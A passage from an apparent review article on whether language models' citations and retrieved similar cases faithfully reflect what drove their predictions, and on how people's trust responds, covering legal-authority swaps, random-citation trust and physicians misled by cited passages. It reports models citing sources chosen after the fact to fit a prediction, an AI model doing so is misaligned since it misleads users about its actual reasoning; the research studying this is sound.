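These interventions change how readily the model cites documents, but nothing suggests that they make it rely more on them. Strengthening the components also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents. A developer could use the method to increase the number of citations without making them more faithful.

The study covers one fairly small model and mostly short factual questions with a single document. Activation patching located the components but not the paths between them. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces its answer, so they could not test directly whether answering and citing are separate processes.

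*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, as they wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. When a citation was correct, the parts of the network that researchers associate with stored knowledge tended to contribute more. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model was using its knowledge to confirm what it had read. Post-rationalisation could produce the same pattern, and their labels record only whether a document supports the sentence that cites it, not whether the model relied on that document.

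### Swapping the legal authority

A legal decision normally names its authority, the law or precedent it is based on. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether the verdicts of seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, depend on the authority the models name. They kept the facts of each dispute the same and replaced the authority. The prompt told the models to reason step by step, name the authority and end with a verdict.

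In an example from the paper, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. Two prompts give these facts. One is about whether the staff violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and the other is about whether they violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles would probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

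The models named the right authority in 66.7–100% of their outputs. This is weak evidence that they applied it, because the prompt told them to name the authority and, on most of the benchmarks, the question had just mentioned it. Their verdicts changed much less consistently. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most responsive model.

| Benchmark | What Sadhu and colleagues replaced | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that changed when the correct one did |
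|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR: human rights cases | Article 8 with Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| SCOTUS: US Supreme Court opinions | Criminal procedure with economic activity, as the area of law | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| ContractNLI: confidentiality agreements | One contractual obligation with another | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD: US precedents | The precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% | Does not apply |

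Some of these changes have nothing to do with the law. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the ECHR question without changing its meaning, 13.8–23.3% of verdicts changed. For every model, replacing the article changed more verdicts than rewording did, so the article had some effect. Replacing the article with a placeholder that has no legal standing changed 10.0–51.7% of verdicts. For two Qwen models, the placeholder changed more verdicts than Article 3 did. The placeholder results are hard to interpret, because it is sensible to find no violation of a rule that does not exist.

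An unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a mistake either, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. In the contract results, the correct answer differed between the two obligations for only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its answer 40% of the time. The models changed theirs 43–50% of the time, which is slightly too often. Qwen3-8B, for instance, changed its answer for eight of the 12 agreements where it should have and five of the 18 where it should not have, so its answers did depend on the obligation, though imperfectly.

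The last column of the table is therefore the fairest test. If the correct verdict changes and the model's does not, at least one of the model's two verdicts is wrong, but the model may still have considered the article and misjudged it. Suppose a model always considers the article, gets each verdict right 80% of the time, and makes independent mistakes. Its verdict changes if it gets both right or both wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, well short of 100%.

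The same calculation helps interpret the ECHR results. Qwen3-8B was right about Article 8 in 88.9% of the cases it answered in the main sample. If it did equally well on Article 3, its verdict should change in about 80% of the cases where the correct verdict changes, but it changed in only 48.1%. Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 69.0%, which predicts a change in about 57% of those cases. Its verdict changed in 53.3%, so ordinary mistakes alone could explain the cases where it didn't. With about 30 cases per model, these figures are imprecise, and Sadhu and colleagues found that most differences between models were not statistically significant.

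The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the highest rate of changed verdicts on the Supreme Court opinions, 76.7%, but a rate of only 40.0% on the human rights cases.

The CaseHOLD result shows that the models seldom needed the cited precedent's name, but not that they ignored what the precedent stood for. Each item is an excerpt from a court opinion that cites a precedent but leaves out the statement of what the precedent decided, which the model has to choose from five options. Sadhu and colleagues replaced only the precedent's name and kept the rest of the excerpt and all five options. The correct option therefore stayed the same, and a model that read the excerpt well should not have changed its choice. In the boiler example, this would be like renaming case B "case Q" without changing its facts or outcome. Sadhu and colleagues make a similar point and base their main conclusion on the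 other three benchmarks.

They also tried to test whether models reach a verdict before naming the authority, by reading a provisional verdict from the model's activations at the end of each sentence. In the human rights cases, the verdict never settled before the model named the article. But the models usually named the article in their first sentence, and the first reading came at the end of that sentence, so the method could hardly have detected a verdict that settled earlier.

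### Which results apply to a named past case

The distinction between correct and faithful citations also applies to past cases, but there a correct citation is even weaker evidence that the prediction depended on the case cited. A document supports an answer about the date of an event only if it gives that date, whereas a past case supports a prediction if it looks similar and had the predicted outcome. The retriever has already picked out the similar cases. In the boiler example, the model can cite case B or C if it predicts two visits and case A if it predicts one, so either prediction would have a correct citation.

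A model could also cite a past case because its wording matches the new report. The risk may be high in systems like TimeCAP, whose summaries share many phrases. A researcher could test this by adding "pressure fell soon after a refill" to the record about the blocked sink and checking whether the model now cites it. The percentages for Command R+ and Qwen would not apply, because those models cited sources for facts rather than comparing cases. The name matching in Llama is even less likely to apply in the same form, since a repair record and a new report seldom share a distinctive name.

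The figures from the legal experiment do not apply to retrieved past cases either, because replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changes the question, while replacing one past case with another leaves the question about the target the same. This makes past cases easier to test. The tests still need a baseline, because if rewording the prompt changes a prediction, any edit to a case might change it too. As with CaseHOLD, changing a case's name is a poor test of whether its content mattered.

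For labelled cases, the closest equivalent of changing a date is changing the recorded outcome. This change is less likely to conflict with what the model learned in training, which probably didn't include how a particular repair ended. The facts of the case need a separate test, because Yao and colleagues found that facts can affect a decision even when no outcome is shown. A citation can be faithful even when the cited case led the model to a worse decision. In their experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the human judges in 94.9% of decisions when it was given no past cases, and less often when it was given any of the sets of unlabelled cases they tried.

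To test the citation in the boiler example, one could change case B's outcome to one visit and record the new prediction and citation. If the prediction reliably changes to one visit over repeated runs, case B influenced it and the original citation was faithful. If the model still predicts two visits but now cites case C, it may have selected the citation to fit the prediction. Cases B and C might also be interchangeable, so a further run should change both outcomes. If the model still predicts two visits when all three cases ended after one, it probably did not need the outcome of the case it cited.

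## How people judge predictions shown with similar cases

Researchers test how people respond to similar cases by showing them predictions with and without the cases, then recording their ratings or decisions. Ratings alone are not enough to judge whether an explanation is useful, because people can like one that doesn't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

### Adding a case with the opposite outcome

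*Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson at Indiana University, tests a system that predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The system finds the most similar of 85 recorded pub visits, comparing sex, build, amount drunk, meal and length of stay, and bases its prediction on that visit.

Each of the 89 participants judged 12 predictions, about half of them wrong, without being told which. They saw the nearest case in one of four ways: alone, with a table of its similarities to the target, with the same comparison in words, or beside the nearest case with the opposite outcome. On five-point scales, they rated whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision making (its *goodness*), whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

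The opposite-outcome case lowered all three ratings compared with the nearest case alone, although Gates and colleagues had expected it to raise them. Convincingness fell by about 0.30 points, trust by about 0.26, and goodness by about 0.25, but the drop in goodness was significant only after they controlled for wrong predictions and for how similar the nearest case was. The two displays that spelled out the similarities did not differ significantly from the nearest case alone.

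The boiler example shows how a case with the opposite outcome can be informative and still lower ratings. Case B, where the pressure fell again after a refill, needed two visits. The most similar repair with the opposite outcome is case A, where nobody had tried a refill. Together they suggest that the failed refill is the fact that matters, which case B alone does not show. But the reader also learns from case A that a boiler with no hot water and no pressure was once fixed in a single visit, which is a reason to doubt the prediction.

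Doubting a prediction is useful if the prediction is wrong. Gates and colleagues found that errors affected all three ratings, but they did not establish whether errors raised or lowered the ratings, or whether the opposite-outcome case lowered trust more when the system was wrong. They also describe an earlier study in which Doyle and colleagues tested such cases with hospital admission decisions and in two other domains. The cases had little effect overall but helped when people thought the recommendation was incorrect, a benefit that an average rating can hide.

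The participants were mostly young, and 90% had a background in science or technology. The task required only common sense. Gates and colleagues suspect that experts in a harder domain would use the opposing case more.

### Trust in random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, studied links to web pages rather than labelled cases. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants got pages that matched the answer, and others got pages chosen at random from earlier participants' questions.

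Ding and colleagues found that average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Even the matching citations were unfaithful. The researchers found them by putting ChatGPT's finished answer into a search engine, so the pages could not have influenced it.

The researchers conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their regression supports this only weakly. A matching citation adds an estimated 0.394 points, and a random one adds 0.268 points less, or about 0.13. Judging from the number of ratings in each group, the standard error of that smaller gain is about 0.1, so it could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that matching citations raised trust more than random ones, although people rarely looked at either closely.

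Participants checked a citation by moving the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, and they trusted those answers less. Ding and colleagues did not assign people to check, so seeing an irrelevant address may have lowered trust, or people who already distrusted an answer may have been more likely to check it. The second explanation fits the theory they were testing, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them. Trust in later answers did not fall after someone checked a random citation, which suggests that many people either didn't notice the mismatch or didn't hold it against the system.

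### Similar cases and wrong predictions

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports that similar cases helped people make better decisions. The 26 participants either judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or guessed someone's profession from an online biography. They first worked through 16 profiles alone, then saw the same profiles again with a model's predictions, six of which were wrong. Half of the predictions came with a display of how much each feature had contributed, and the rest came with the two most similar training cases, each shown with its true outcome and the model's prediction.

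| Condition | Accuracy, income | Accuracy, biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Person with prediction and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with prediction and two similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and does not compare the target with its two nearest neighbours. Chen and colleagues picked the neighbours separately, by distance. The display therefore did not faithfully explain how the model reached its prediction, but people did better with it than either they or the model did alone.

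Much of the benefit seems to come from seeing the model's mistakes on the neighbours. The published counts, summed over both tasks, show that participants corrected a wrong prediction in 20 of 23 decisions when the model had also misjudged both neighbours, but in only 9 of 33 when it had been right about both. No correct prediction in the experiment appeared beside two misjudged neighbours, so seeing two such mistakes never led participants to reject a correct prediction.

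TimeCAP's display shows what happened on a past day but not what the system would have forecast for it. A designer could add that forecast by running the model on each retrieved case with the outcome hidden and showing the prediction next to the recorded outcome.

The sample was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Compared with working alone, the gain from similar cases was statistically significant for the biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07). Part of this gain may come from seeing each profile a second time, although participants shown feature weights also saw each profile twice, and the weights helped much less. However, when a participant had first been wrong and the model was right, feature weights led to the correct answer more often than similar cases did.

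Showing people similar cases as explanations can also make a model's mistakes seem more correct to them. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports this effect in two experiments, with 349 participants in all, on a network that reads handwritten digits. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, likewise found that such explanations affected only how people perceived errors.

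A sloppy 9 that the network classifies as a 4 probably looks like a more reasonable mistake next to 4s of the same shape. People may still have noticed the error. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), a later study in which people also rated how correct classifications were, counts any rating of 2 or lower as recognising a mistake, so a rating can rise a little and still count as recognition. The similar cases may have helped people understand why the network was wrong, which is useful for debugging but risky when they are deciding whether to accept its answer.

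Other results are less favourable than those of Chen and colleagues. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) warns that high-quality examples can deceive people. It cites Morrison and colleagues, who found that domain experts were more easily misled by correct examples attached to wrong advice. It also cites Wang and Yin, who found that feature-based explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, while examples did not. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), experts worked under time limits with a language-processing model whose explanations included influential training examples. In every condition, the experts and the model together scored at least 9.5 F1 points below the model alone.

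### Decisions with language models

The most recent experiments use language models, but they show people written explanations, web sources or medical passages instead of labelled cases. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

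| What Theta provided | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, probably because the linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could find that it contradicted Theta. Participants opened sources for only about a quarter of the responses that included them.

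Participants' ratings would not have revealed any of this. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, they rated the quality of its justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had produced these explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, for example by answering "yes" to the Brazil question and then giving population figures that imply "no", and people relied less on these three.

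Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. 46 physicians answered 16 questions each. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw the system's answer and its passages. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

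Whether they accepted the advice was closely linked to whether they thought a passage supported it.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The system was right more often when physicians saw support for its answer, so perceived support was a good guide on average. It was misleading when a passage about the right disease or drug seemed to support a wrong answer. In that situation, physicians abandoned a correct answer 15 times out of 23.

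These numbers do not show that the citations caused the switches. Physicians judged the passages after seeing the system's answer, so those who already found it persuasive may have judged the passages more generously. No group saw the answer without citations, and there were only 23 decisions. Similar cases could carry the same risk, because a retriever picks them for resembling the target, and readers can easily mistake resemblance for support.

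### Learning about the domain and predicting the model

Similar cases might help a person spot a wrong prediction, learn something about the domain, or predict what the model will do next. There is less evidence for the last two benefits than for the first.

Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and some picked up new clues from the cases. One participant first thought a biography was a psychologist's, but switched to "teacher" after noticing that it shared an organisation with a similar case and working out that the organisation had to do with teaching. Another saw that a profile and two professors' biographies all mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, and correctly rejected the model's prediction of "teacher". The clues helped with these decisions, but finding out whether the participants learned anything lasting would require testing them later on new profiles without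 showing them any cases.

None of the experiments above asked people to predict the model's next output. The Indiana participants rated whether they would trust future decisions, but a person can trust a system without knowing what it will do. The closest evidence is a study by Warren and colleagues that Gates and colleagues summarise. It also used blood-alcohol predictions and compared causal explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe how a different input would change the prediction. The counterfactual explanations made people slightly better at predicting the system's output. Unlike a past case, which only records what happened to someone else, these explanations describe the system's behaviour directly.

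Researchers could test whether similar cases help people anticipate a model's predictions by showing people a prediction with its cases, changing one fact of the new case or the recorded outcome of one similar case, and asking what the model will now predict. People would probably have done badly on the refund requests, where showing the largest models approved cases seemed to make them less likely to approve a request.

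### Whether an unfaithful explanation can still help

Chen and colleagues' results are the best evidence that similar cases can help people judge a prediction even when the model did not use those cases. The random forest did not use the neighbours to make its predictions, but they still provided real information about what had happened to similar people and where the model had been wrong about them. Leake made the same point against Dodge when he distinguished support for an answer from trust in a system.

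Unfaithful cases can even be stronger evidence than faithful ones. In the boiler example, suppose one and two visits are equally likely at first, the past cases favour two visits by three to one, and the model's prediction favours it by four to one. If the model made its prediction without the cases, and its errors are unrelated to theirs, a plumber can multiply the two. The odds become twelve to one, a probability of about 92%. If the prediction is simply a vote over those cases, it adds nothing to them, and the probability stays at 75%. A reader who treats a faithful display as two separate pieces of evidence will be overconfident. (The odds are invented.)

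This advantage disappears if the system looks for cases that agree with its prediction. Chen and colleagues chose neighbours only by their distance from the target, so the neighbours could contradict the model's prediction. Ding and colleagues' search engine started from the finished answer, and a language model that picks a case to cite after predicting can do much the same. If supporting cases would have turned up for either prediction, they don't help the reader judge which one is right.

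The argument against unfaithful explanations is that people also use them to judge the prediction. If a reader notices that a displayed case has the wrong outcome on record, that error is a reason to distrust the prediction only if the model relied on that case. An unfaithful explanation may therefore lead the reader to reject a good prediction because of a flaw in a case the model never used, or to accept a bad one because the displayed cases look sound.

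The problem is worse for anyone who wants to change the result. A customer who proves that a cited refund case differs from theirs has not addressed the actual reason for the denial. Similarly, the model may repeat a mistake even after an operator corrects the record of a cited case.

Both sides can be right because people use the cases for different tasks. Someone deciding about a single target needs relevant cases chosen without regard to the prediction, including any that contradict it. These cases don't have to be faithful, meaning that the model actually used them. Someone who wants to contest a decision, repair the system or predict its behaviour does need to know which cases the model used. The experiments so far mostly concern the first task, and even there the evidence for unfaithful cases comes largely from tests with 26 people and a random forest. No one has yet run the same test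 on a language model with labelled cases in its prompt.
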